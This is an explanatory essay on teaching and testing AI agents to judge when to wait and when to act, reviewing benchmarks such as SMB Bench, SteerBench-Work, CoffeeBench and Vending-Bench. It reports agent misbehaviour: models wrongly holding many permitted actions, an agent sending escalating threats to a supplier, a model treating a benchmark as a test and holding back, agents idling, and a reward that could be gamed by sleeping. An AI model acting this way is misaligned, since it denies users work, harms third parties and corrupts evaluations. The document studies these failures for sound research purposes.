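A model with ten spare seconds should usually keep thinking if it is solving a mathematics problem, but do nothing if it is waiting for a database to restart, because more thinking won't make the database start sooner. She et al. point out that mathematics and coding tasks hide the problem of waiting, since the time a model takes to write its answer typically fills the time the task requires, leaving no gap in which the agent has to wait.

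The Timely-RL reward would therefore work badly for a database restart, because an agent can also earn it by sleeping until the deadline. A better reward would measure lateness from the moment the database was ready and also count checks and needless restarts.

A developer could still combine parts of the two methods. The speed of restarts could vary during training, as the timer did for Ma and colleagues, so that the agent learns to use the log of past restarts instead of memorising 45 seconds. To put the task first, as Watson and colleagues do, the reward could be 1 for a restart that the agent completes and reports truthfully, plus a bonus of up to 0.1, given only on success, for noticing quickly and with few checks that the restart has finished. An agent could still score higher by succeeding 91% of the time with the full bonus than by always succeeding without it. The restart would also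 have to finish during the training episode, so this reward could not teach an agent about results that arrive weeks later.

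## Training on consequences that arrive weeks later

When a restart finishes within a minute, one training episode can contain both the agent's decision to wait and the result. Results take longer in business. An agent that delivers only part of a restaurant's order in April may lose that customer in May, after making hundreds of other decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler built to test whether current models can handle such delayed results and whether training helps.

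### One score for ninety mornings

An agent in SMB Bench gets a single score after 90 simulated days. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 26 model calls a day, so roughly 2,300 calls share that score. GRPO would give them all the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that under such uniform credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

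A value function can give different decisions different credit, but credit from a late reward takes many updates to reach the early decisions. Suppose all estimates start at zero, each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target, and a reward of 100 arrives at the end. The estimate for the last decision rises by 10, which then raises the estimate for the decision before it by 1, and the one before that by 0.1. Repeated updates eventually correct the early estimates, but *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number required can grow exponentially with the delay.

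The learner could instead average the final scores of all episodes that included a particular decision, but those scores also vary for other reasons. If quarterly profits have a standard deviation of $5,000 and the decision is worth $100, the learner needs about 20,000 quarters with the decision and 20,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error.

The agent's own actions can also distort the evidence. Suppose a wholesaler sells 9 kg of potatoes on a day when the shelf is empty for 8 of its 16 opening hours. Demand was probably about 18 kg:

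estimated demand = amount sold × 16 ÷ (16 − hours out of stock)

An agent that mistakes sales for demand will order 9 kg again, sell 9 kg again and conclude that its forecast was right. Waiting longer won't correct the error, because each new day produces the same misleading figure.

### Moving a late reward to the decision that earned it

RUDDER's solution is to move the reward. A neural network goes through the episode and predicts the final score after every step. Each step then earns the change in that prediction:

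new reward = predicted final score after the step − predicted final score before it

In one experiment, called Trace-Back, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect its reward. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points at step 2 and gains 150 at step 20, for a total of 100. Any other start earns 50 points at step 2 and nothing later. Suppose the agent begins by moving at random, with a one in 16 chance of making both correct moves. A perfect predictor would then give the following rewards.

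| Step | Original reward | Predicted final score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | – | 53.1 | – |
| 1: up | 0 | 62.5 | +9.4 |
| 2: right | −50 | 100 | +37.5 |
| 3 to 19: random moves | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 20: last move | +150 | 100 | 0 |

The correct second move now earns 37.5 points immediately instead of losing 50. A wrong move loses 12.5, because the prediction falls from 62.5 to 50. RUDDER also adds the starting prediction of 53.1 to the first reward, so the total is still 100.

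The predictions come from an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that can stay unchanged until something relevant happens. *Blog post to RUDDER*, the ml-jku research group's introduction to its own method, uses the example of an agent that needs a key to open the door to a treasure room. The expected score jumps when the agent picks up the key and again when it opens the door. The network has nothing to learn from the steps in between, even if there are thousands of them.

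This property is useful for teaching an agent to wait. With a good predictor, sleeping during a healthy restart would receive a reward of about zero, because the forecast would hardly change. A needless second restart would lower the forecast and be penalized immediately, even if the episode had a long time left to run.

If the predictions are wrong, RUDDER adds the difference to the reward at the end of the episode, so the total reward and the best policy stay the same, although learning may be slow. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER ended with a higher score than ordinary PPO in 29 and a lower one in 23. The improvement was largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and that the method can create spurious rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory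 Reward* (2023) reviews some simpler later methods, one of which divides the final score evenly among the steps.

### Why a log is not enough

Zhang found 56 credit assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, and 31 of them are wholly or partly for agents. Some train a second model to judge each step, and others restart from an intermediate point several times and compare the results. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for each step, and adjusts the mixture at each step based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. This gave the highest average success rates among the methods compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping, but the results of those tasks don't take weeks to arrive.

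Any method that learns only from logs can confuse cause and effect. Suppose a buyer takes special care of a restaurant's deliveries only after an angry phone call, and the log doesn't include phone calls. In the log, special care tends to come just before the restaurant leaves, so a predictor may score it as harmful. Zhang proves that the same log can fit a world where an action helps and another where it does harm. More logs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

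Comparing different actions from the same restored state, as *Agents' Last Doubt* proposed for tests, avoids this problem. If everything afterwards follows the same rules, the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. The software has to restore the whole environment, including anything the agent can't see, rather than just give the model the same text again.

### A wholesaler whose customers remember

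SMB Bench makes this kind of replay possible. The agent buys for a wholesaler that sells 18 to 20 kinds of fresh produce to passing shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each simulated morning starts a new conversation, in which the agent sees its saved notes and a summary of the business. It can make up to 60 tool calls to search the records, compare suppliers, place orders and update its notes before it ends the day.

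A standing instruction called shortfall cover determines what happens when there isn't enough stock for a restaurant's order. If cover is on, the software buys the missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. If it is off, the restaurant gets less than it ordered and the wholesaler pays 5% compensation. Cover is expensive on the day, but in some quarters customers react to short deliveries by gradually ordering less. In those quarters, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of 10% shortfalls.

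Six businesses each run under three conditions, which makes 18 tasks. Customers don't react to shortfalls in normal quarters, but they do in customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable for orders placed from day 21 onwards. The agent sees the same information on the first morning under all three conditions, so it can only learn which one it is in from later events.

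The score is the change in the value of the business, minus an estimate of what its dissatisfied customers would have bought over the next 28 days. Without this deduction, an agent could neglect its customers in the last few weeks with little effect on its score. The deduction serves much the same purpose as partial-episode bootstrapping, which counts the value of what would happen after an artificial time limit.

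Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each task and scored 859 of the 864 runs. They compared the models with a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the last 14 days, correcting for empty shelves. The rule counts stock on hand and on the way, then orders enough to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. It therefore avoids the mistake that Sterman's beer game players made, but it never responds to a change in conditions. The table shows average quarterly profits, with the last two conditions combined as "changed" quarters.

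| Buyer | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
| Grok 4.7 | $5,711 | −$9,939 | −$4,722 |
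| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

Only the top three models beat the rule, and Fable 5.2's small lead in changed quarters could be due to chance. A more elaborate program based on wholesalers' practices covered every customer from the first day and averaged $10,795.

The difference between normal and changed quarters is more informative than the ranking. The fixed rule earns about $5,500 less in changed quarters. Opus 5.5 almost matches the rule in normal quarters but earns about $12,700 less in changed ones, so its main weakness is handling delayed consequences rather than buying produce. The benchmark probably exaggerates how much this matters in an ordinary business, because the researchers kept only delayed effects that did measurable damage in at least four of the six businesses.

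### Noticing without acting

A closer study of nine of the models included 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time. On day 33 of one quarter, Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand, and it turned on cover on day 71.

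The 3.7% figure understates how often agents made the right decision. Gemini 4 Argon had covered every customer by day 14 in all its customer-loss quarters, and GPT-6 Astra had covered nearly everything. An agent that is already protecting its customers has little to notice and no need to change what it is doing. Most companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the written evidence is also incomplete. Two OpenAI models explained in their notes why they had held back an order in 91 cases, but the summaries of their reasoning never included the explanation.

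To check whether the models learned during a quarter, the researchers compared how much each model increased its cover after day 14 in customer-loss quarters and in normal ones. They had these records for 15 of the 16 models, and none of the 15 increased its cover by a clearly larger amount when customers were leaving.

In one Gemini 4 Argon run, the agent did solve the credit assignment problem. It had covered two customers on day 2 and left four uncovered. On day 10, it found that the four had cut their orders by 40 to 50% while the other two were ordering as much as before, and it covered the four that morning. The orders from the two covered customers showed what the others would probably have ordered without the short deliveries.

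The agents also bought too little produce. All nine models bought 5 to 42% less than the fixed rule, and runs that bought less earned less. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent had written down a forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. After broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage but kept ordering too little, and the broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

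The researchers took 50 cases in which two models had noted after a long shortage that they should buy more. The models raised their orders in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed the cases with the noted orders placed, quarterly profit rose by an amount equal to 1.3 to 2.7% of sales, so the agents would have done better to follow their notes.

This suggests that agents don't have a general bias towards action. The coding agents in FixedBench changed code they should have left alone, but these agents ordered too little, even though they made many tool calls every morning. They may have ordered too little because the accounts record spoiled food but not sales lost to empty shelves.

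### The same gap with immediate feedback

Delay can't be the only reason that agents fail to act on what they know. In April 2025, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues reported a similar gap between knowing and acting in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using bandit problems where every reward arrives immediately. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models had 50 turns to find the best of 5, 10 or 20 options, such as coloured buttons.

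The models settled too early on whichever option had done best so far. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only about 65% of them and the smallest tried 40%. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action earned little.

To separate knowledge from action, the researchers asked the 27-billion model to use a standard method called upper confidence bound:

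score of an option = average reward so far + bonus for having tried it rarely

The model had to calculate the options' scores and pick the option with the highest score. Its calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. When they did, the model chose that option in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it chose the best of the options it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. Regret fell, and the smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the options. It also copied its most frequent action less often. The rate fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but it remained high after many repetitions. An extra reward of 1 for trying something new raised the share of options tried from 50% to 70%. Making the models try every option once helped even more. The researchers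 conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the 87% and 21% figures come from the largest model, which they didn't train.

Two studies support parts of this. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that language models still explored too little when choosing between two options. Making their outputs more random changed their apparent behaviour but not their underlying strategy. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a version of the upper confidence bound test on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read scientific papers. When the model's reasoning was correct, it chose the right option 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% before training, but its reasoning was correct in only 16.5% of steps.

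The gap also appears in longer simulations. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a startup for a simulated year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one task at a time, but accepted four on the next turn and averaged about seven at once. Grok 4.20 wrote that it had one month of money left but didn't change its behaviour.

Taking one task at a time requires patience in YC-Bench, because staff divide their time among active tasks and each deadline starts when the agent accepts the task. Suppose four tasks each take ten days alone and have a 20-day deadline. An agent that accepts each task only after finishing the last meets every deadline, while one that accepts all four at once finishes them all on day 40, too late. But the prompt told agents to have tasks running at all times and to run several at once when possible. Sonnet's behaviour may reflect following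 the prompt or poor planning as much as impatience, and the benchmark doesn't show which. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) also found that models struggled to combine planning with adapting to new information in a 500-day business simulation.

### Practising from archived mornings

Bansal and colleagues next tried to train an open model to do better. They trained it on data from four of the six businesses, used the fifth to choose between methods, and held back the sixth until the end.

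Two early attempts failed. In the first, a model received a reward for each morning's order of onions. The reward rose but quarterly profit fell, because the orders affect each other. Products on the same truck share a delivery fee, for example, and all purchases draw on the same cash.

In the second, they trained Qwen3.6-35B to imitate 65,235 tool calls from the most profitable runs. It became better at predicting those calls, but in 17 of 24 attempts to take over a business on day 60, it made fatal errors such as malformed tool calls. It never beat the run it took over from. The archive contained the successful models' actions but not their private reasoning, which may be why copying the actions didn't work.

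The successful approach began with better instructions for a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers told it how to adjust sales figures to account for empty shelves and gave it advice from wholesalers, including to cover every customer from the first day unless local prices were too high.

They then trained the model to continue old runs. The simulator restored an archived run to a morning between days 60 and 85, and the model played the rest of the quarter four times. A continuation scored 1 if it finished with a higher profit than the archived run and 0 otherwise. The training signal was

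credit = (score − group average) ÷ group average

If exactly one of the four succeeds, it gets +3 and the others get −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, they all get zero. The next table shows four continuations from the same morning, day 60 of a supplier-shock quarter. The archived run had lost $3,632.

| Continuation | Goods not delivered to customers | Quarterly profit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
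| First | 19 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
| Second | 30 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
| Switched cover off | 110 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
| Ran out of cash | 60 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

All four continuations share the same first 60 days, so none of them gets credit or blame for decisions made in that period. This shortens the credit assignment problem from 90 days to between 5 and 30, but every decision within a continuation still gets the same credit.

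Scoring continuations as 1 or 0 also avoids a problem with using profit directly. A crash counts as a loss of $65,000. Suppose one continuation crashes and the other three each lose $20,000. A common method subtracts the average of the other three results from each result. For each survivor, that average is −$35,000, so a poor result receives a credit of +$15,000. When the researchers trained on profit this way, 69% of continuations finished, compared with 94% under 1-or-0 scoring.

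The training run used only 64 continuations and about $600 of computing. Afterwards, the researchers added two rules based on the records of the training businesses. The model had to keep cover on for every customer from the first day, even when prices were high, and to stock no more of an item than it could sell before the item's price was due to be cut. On the sealed business, the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same final instructions, including these rules, and ran each for 12 quarters.

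| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times it switched cover off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Quarters with full cover from the first day | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model more consistent but not noticeably better at recognising hidden demand. The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of $3,700. Heavy losses fell from 25% to 8% of quarters, a difference of two quarters. On the fifth business, the trained model did better only because one untrained run crashed, and the selection rule the researchers had set in advance picked the untrained model.

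The prompt probably mattered more than training. Without any training, Qwen3.8 averaged a loss of $8,599 on the fifth business with its original prompt and a profit of $1,216 with the final one. Even small changes in wording had large effects. When the prompt allowed the model to drop "clearly uneconomic" cover, the model went back to switching cover on and off. Customers then went short by 456 kg per quarter, compared with 8 to 16 kg without the exception.

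The trained model still lost money, largely because it ordered too late. It kept an average of 0.89 days of stock when deliveries took 1.32 days, so it relied on expensive local purchases on 72 of the 90 days. These purchases cost $11,868 per quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and about 90% of that money was spent when a suitable wholesale offer had been available. The likely cause is the researchers' limit on how much the model could stock. In five of the 12 quarters, the model ran so low on cash that some of the cover it had promised failed.

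### Whether keeping cover on is a form of waiting

A buyer with cover on pays extra today for a benefit that may take weeks to appear. Switching it off after one expensive morning is like restarting a database after thirty seconds, because the agent abandons its decision before it could see the result. In its worst test quarter, the untrained model calculated that covering one order of onions would cost about 11 times the penalty for a short delivery. The calculation included only that morning's costs, not what customers would do later. The model then switched off cover 31 times in two days. Customers went short by 441 kg, and the estimated loss of future orders was $4,177.

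By this measure, the trained model had learned to leave a decision alone, which is part of waiting. But a waiting agent also plans to check the result, and there is little sign that this model did. It never switched cover off in the normal or customer-loss quarters of the sealed test, even though in normal quarters customers don't react to shortfalls and the extra expense protects no future orders. Its instructions also told it to keep cover on, so it may have learned to follow instructions more reliably rather than to allow for delayed effects.

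Full cover also prevents the agent from finding out whether customers react to short deliveries, because no customer ever receives one. The agent could leave one or two small customers uncovered for ten days and compare their orders with the others', as happened, apparently without planning, in the Gemini 4 Argon run. This risks losing those customers, but it gives the agent a result to wait for and a date on which to decide.

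The agent could then carry the lesson into later quarters without retraining. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe StepLearn, a method that lets an agent use a new lesson on its next step. The agent keeps the lesson for later episodes only if the lesson's predictions come true in episodes other than the one it came from. With GPT-5-mini, the success rate was 84.0% on household tasks, compared with 71.3% for the best alternative, and 59.9% on web tasks, compared with 55.6%. But the web episodes lasted at most 25 actions, whereas each test of a lesson about losing customers would take several simulated weeks.

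## Checking that the agent has not become passive

Training an agent to wait can also teach it to wait when it should act. A developer who counts only needless actions won't notice this problem. Whether to accept the trained agent depends on how often it acts needlessly, how often it waits too long, and how serious each kind of error is.

### What the two errors cost

Here is an invented example. An agent handles 1,000 cases, and in 100 of them it should wait.

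| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when it should wait (100 cases) | 35 | 12 |
| Waits when it should act (900 cases) | 0 | 180 |
| All errors | 35 | 192 |

Across all 1,000 cases, the trained agent makes more than five times as many errors as before, although a test containing only the first 100 would show a two-thirds reduction. Training prevents 23 wrong actions but adds 180 wrong waits, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than 180 ÷ 23, or about 7.8, times as much damage as a wrong wait. If a needless restart causes ten minutes of outage, the developer should accept the new agent when a wrong wait causes one minute of outage, but keep the old one when it causes two.

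For the general rule, let q be the share of cases in which waiting is right, a the fall in the rate of wrong actions, and b the rise in the rate of wrong waits. Training pays if

q × a × cost of a wrong action > (1 − q) × b × cost of a wrong wait

which is the same as

cost of a wrong action ÷ cost of a wrong wait > (1 − q) ÷ q × b ÷ a

In the example, q is 0.1, a is 0.23 and b is 0.20, so the right side is 9 × 0.87, or about 7.8. The next table changes only q.

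| Share of cases that call for waiting | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 |
| 25% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 7.8 |
| 2% | 43 |

Many tests contain equal numbers of both kinds of case. On such a test, the invented agent's error rate falls from 17.5% to 16%, so training seems to have helped slightly. A developer should therefore take the two error rates from the test but estimate q from records of real work.

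The test also needs enough cases in which acting is right. If both errors are equally harmful and q is 10%, a 23-point fall in wrong actions offsets a rise of only about 2.6 points in wrong waits. An agent that makes no wrong waits in 20 such cases could still have a true rate of almost 14%. To rule out a rate above 2.6% with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 120 such cases with no wrong waits.

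The cases where the agent should act should closely match the ones where it should wait. If every "wait" case involves a restart and every "act" case a full disk, an agent can pass by always waiting after a restart, and it will then fail to step in when a restart has crashed. Matched pairs like those in AgentAbstain prevent this. FixedBench's half-fixed bugs, for example, exposed agents that were too reluctant to edit.

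### Holding back when the evidence is clear

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) measures both errors at the moment before an agent does something with outside consequences, such as sending an email or making a payment. In each of 106 scenarios, a model reads the user's request, the proposed action and the available evidence, then decides whether the action should go ahead. The correct decision is to approve the action in 56 scenarios and hold it in the other 50. Asking a question, requesting approval and escalating to a person all count as holding. Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, ran each scenario five times, and counted the majority answer.

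The models wrongly held 471 of the 1,677 actions they should have approved (28.1%) and wrongly approved 15 of the 1,500 they should have held (1.0%). The two groups are close in size, so the mix of scenarios doesn't explain the difference. All 30 combinations got more scenarios right than always holding (47.2%) or always approving (52.8%) would.

Some scenarios retell well-known incidents, and 13 others are "mirrors" that look similar but include evidence that the action is safe. In one incident, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, although a legal review has found the method of calculating the debts unlawful. All 30 combinations chose to wait. In the mirror, the agent is about to send one notice to one person, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process. Only six combinations approved it. In another mirror, none approved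 a credit-limit increase that had passed its fairness checks. Overall, the models were right on 98.5% of the incidents and 63.8% of the mirrors. The mirrors don't match the incidents perfectly. For example, the debt mirror changes the number of recipients as well as the evidence.

Wrongful holds remain more common than wrongful approvals under two checks. The first excludes 17 scenarios in which the test software had added a risk warning by matching keywords, sometimes because an audit tool's name contained "eval" or "score". Without them, the rates are 19.4% for wrongful holds and 1.25% for wrongful approvals. The second check uses labels chosen by a majority of three human raters, which give rates of 41.1% and 0.36%. But these labels also shrink the gap between incidents and mirrors from about 35 points to about 4, so the evidence that models react to a resemblance to famous incidents is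 weak.

The size of the difference is also uncertain, because nobody measured whether the two groups of scenarios were equally difficult. Of the 50 actions the models should have held, 24 came from publicised incidents, which the models may have recognised. Many of the actions they should have approved came with a warning sign and separate evidence that resolved it. The difference would have been smaller if the actions to hold had been harder to judge and the actions to approve had been easier.

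This result seems to contradict FixedBench and AgentAbstain, which found that agents often act when they shouldn't. But those agents were carrying out a task themselves, whereas these models were reviewing a proposed action. Their prompt called them "a steering policy for background agents" and listed reasons to ask a person, and the researchers didn't test other wordings. A model may be too cautious when reviewing actions and too eager when carrying out a task, so developers should test it in the role it will have.

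The results also show how the cost rule applies to a change other than training.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | Off | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | High | 0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 0% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | High | 0% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Minimal | 4% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 2% | 33.9% |

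More reasoning improved GPT-5.4 nano and made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worse, however the two kinds of error are weighted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it reduced wrongful approvals but increased wrongful holds. If one action in ten should be held, the extra reasoning helps Gemini 3.5 Flash only if a wrongful approval is more than about 80 times as harmful as a wrongful hold. This figure is rough because the two-point fall in wrongful approvals comes from a single scenario.

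Serdar and Mertayak plan to use a stricter rule when they train models on this task. They will count a trained model as better only if it makes fewer wrongful holds, or gives more consistent answers, without making more wrongful approvals. The equivalent for an agent learning to wait would be fewer needless actions with no increase in wrong waits. This rule doesn't require estimating how much harm each kind of error does, but it rejects some changes that would reduce total harm. It would reject the invented agent even if a wrong action did 20 times as much harm as a wrong wait.

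### Agents that drift into idleness

A single decision can't show whether an agent gradually stops working during a long job. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a simulated 90-day coffee trade. Six agents manage two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The model being tested runs one of the roasters, buying green coffee, roasting it and selling it to the retailers. Each action takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day, and the agent can end its day early with a tool called wait_for_next_day. This carries little risk, because a new offer or message can wake the agent again before closing time.

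For comparison, the researchers ran a program that does nothing except end each day. In the current version of the benchmark, it loses $2,806. Under the simulation's rules, it pays $2,700 in operating costs and loses about $176 of coffee to spoilage, but earns about $70 in interest on its unspent cash. Every model did better, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, earned an average of $15,925.

The first version, from June 2026, documents an agent becoming idle. Claude Haiku 4.5 spent an average of about 40 of the 90 days doing nothing except ending the day. Five of the other six models had no such days, and Kimi K2.6 averaged four. Haiku's idle periods began on days 26, 66 and 25 in its three runs. It kept writing coherent assessments and plans while repeatedly choosing to wait, and lost an average of $630.

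The cause is unclear. The agent may have been copying the earlier waits in its history, so that each idle day made the next wait more likely. Schmied and colleagues found this kind of copying in a small Gemma model, but nobody has tested whether it explains Haiku's behaviour. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 earned $5,040 in the current version at its highest reasoning setting.

The program that only waits is a useful baseline, but an agent can beat it and still be too passive. In the first version, the program lost $2,765, and Haiku 4.5 finished more than $2,100 ahead of it despite being idle for almost half the time. Counting calls to the waiting tool isn't a reliable check either. In the current version, Sonnet 5.5 made about 118 per run, compared with 82 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lost money. An agent that acts more doesn't always do better. Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged $5,559 with 621 actions at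 low reasoning effort and $3,559 with 968 actions at its highest effort, although its low-effort results varied widely.

A better test checks whether anything needed doing on each idle day. Ending the day is sensible if all the agent's coffee is in the roaster and nobody has made an offer, but not if a retailer's offer is about to expire. The tester should check busy days too, since even busy agents in SMB Bench ordered too little.

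### Both errors in one vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found that some agents were too impatient and others too passive in the same job. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods by email, and they arrived a few days later. The models are now old, but the records of their runs show how misjudging a delivery can ruin a business.

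After placing an order, an agent received an email with the expected delivery date. Agents often assumed that the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, although they could arrive later in the day. The attempt to restock the machine then failed, and the agent treated this as a crisis. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It sent the supplier increasingly threatening emails every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. Both agents could have recovered by checking the stock again.

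Other agents waited too much. OpenAI's o3-mini had periods when it only moved on to the next day, without restocking or contacting suppliers. Without the daily fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more and seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. With only five runs per setting, this is weak evidence, but it suggests a risk in training. If the reward doesn't penalize delay, an agent has little reason to stop waiting.

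Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Vending-Bench, runs for a simulated year, and some deliveries arrive late or never (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Andon Labs, which made both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These totals don't show how much of the shortfall comes from passivity, since an agent can also lose money by accepting bad prices.

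An agent may also hold back because it thinks it is in a test. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on this benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the test, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and placed only orders too small for wholesale prices. If suspicion caused the caution, the same agent might be less passive in a real shop, so a developer should compare test results with records from a limited trial on real work.

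### When deciding takes too long

An agent is also waiting while it decides whether to act. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay with RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The model reads a description of the game and chooses from the available actions. In the paused version, the game stops while the model responds, and in the live version, it keeps running with the model's previous action still in effect. Scores measure progress from 0 to 100.

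In a comparison on six types of game, GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a model built for quick choices, took about half a second. When the games were paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model saw the board. The model took 0.82 seconds to respond, but the snake moved every 0.67 seconds. The snake had already moved down when the turn took effect, so the turn led it into a fatal obstacle.

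Speed alone wasn't enough. The model GLiClass responded faster than Jev but averaged only 4.42. The best of the 13 models tested averaged 16.62 and took 0.82 seconds per response.

Delays that would be harmless in most office work hurt performance in these games, so the size of the effect won't carry over. Nineteen seconds is negligible during a 40-minute data transfer, but it is over 40% of a 45-second restart. Slow decisions can also cause stale actions, such as restarting a database that came up while the agent was reasoning. The tester should therefore record action age, Pan and colleagues' term for the time between an observation and the resulting action taking effect.

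Running the same tasks with the clock paused and with it live can show why an agent fails. If the agent leaves healthy restarts alone and catches crashed ones only when the clock is paused, its judgement is good but it decides too slowly. It probably needs a faster model or a simpler decision rule, and further training in when to wait may not help.

The researchers improved Jev by having GPT-6.1-sol study its failures between games and write instructions for it. They tested each new set of instructions on separate tasks and adopted it only for the types of game in which it raised the average score. For Mario and the obstacle-avoidance game Temple, the second round of instructions lowered the score, so they kept the first. Jev's average on a final set of unseen tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19. A developer could test a new waiting policy in the same way, accepting or rejecting it separately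 for restarts, data transfers and deliveries. But the developer should also compare both error rates and the harm each kind of error causes, because the average score can rise even when wrong waits become more common.

### Four checks before deployment

The last test should run the old and new agents on the same cases, using the real harness and a live clock. The following cases are based on the database restart, and a developer would need to adapt them for other jobs.

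| Check | Example | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Varied delays | Jobs that take ten seconds, 45 seconds and 20 minutes, including some longer than any in training | It waits longer for slower jobs and doesn't interrupt healthy ones |
| An event that never comes | A restart that has crashed but still shows "pending" | It investigates or reports the problem before the time limit |
| An event that comes early | A restart that finishes or fails after five seconds | It notices soon enough for the job |
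| An upper limit on waiting | An agent that keeps choosing to sleep | The harness stops the wait and returns control or alerts a person |

For the first check, the agent needs access to a log of earlier jobs.

The second check should include monitoring tasks as well as crashed jobs, because an agent that treats both alike will fail one of them. If the user asks the agent to watch for an email until six o'clock and no email arrives, the agent should still be watching at six. If a restart never finishes, the agent should step in much sooner.

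For the third check, the tester should also include an event that happens just before the agent starts waiting, because SentinelBench's wait_for tool could miss it. If a crash happens five seconds into a 55-second sleep, the agent will notice it 50 seconds late, so the agent may need a harness that can wake it.

The harness should enforce the upper limit on waiting, because an agent that has become passive may also ignore an instruction to stop waiting. The harness should measure the time from the start of the job, so that the agent can't reset the limit by checking again.

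The developer can set the limit by weighing the same two errors. Suppose, as before, that 90% of restarts succeed in an average of 45 seconds, with a standard deviation of ten, that the rest crash, and that the agent restarts the database again at the limit. Raising the limit from 65 to 75 seconds prevents needless interruptions in about 1.9% of all restarts. It also extends the outage by ten seconds in the 10% that crash, or an average of one second per restart. The higher limit is therefore better if a needless interruption does more harm than about 52 seconds of outage. Interrupting a healthy restart at 65 seconds typically adds about 42 seconds of outage, so the lower limit is slightly better unless the interruption does further damage.

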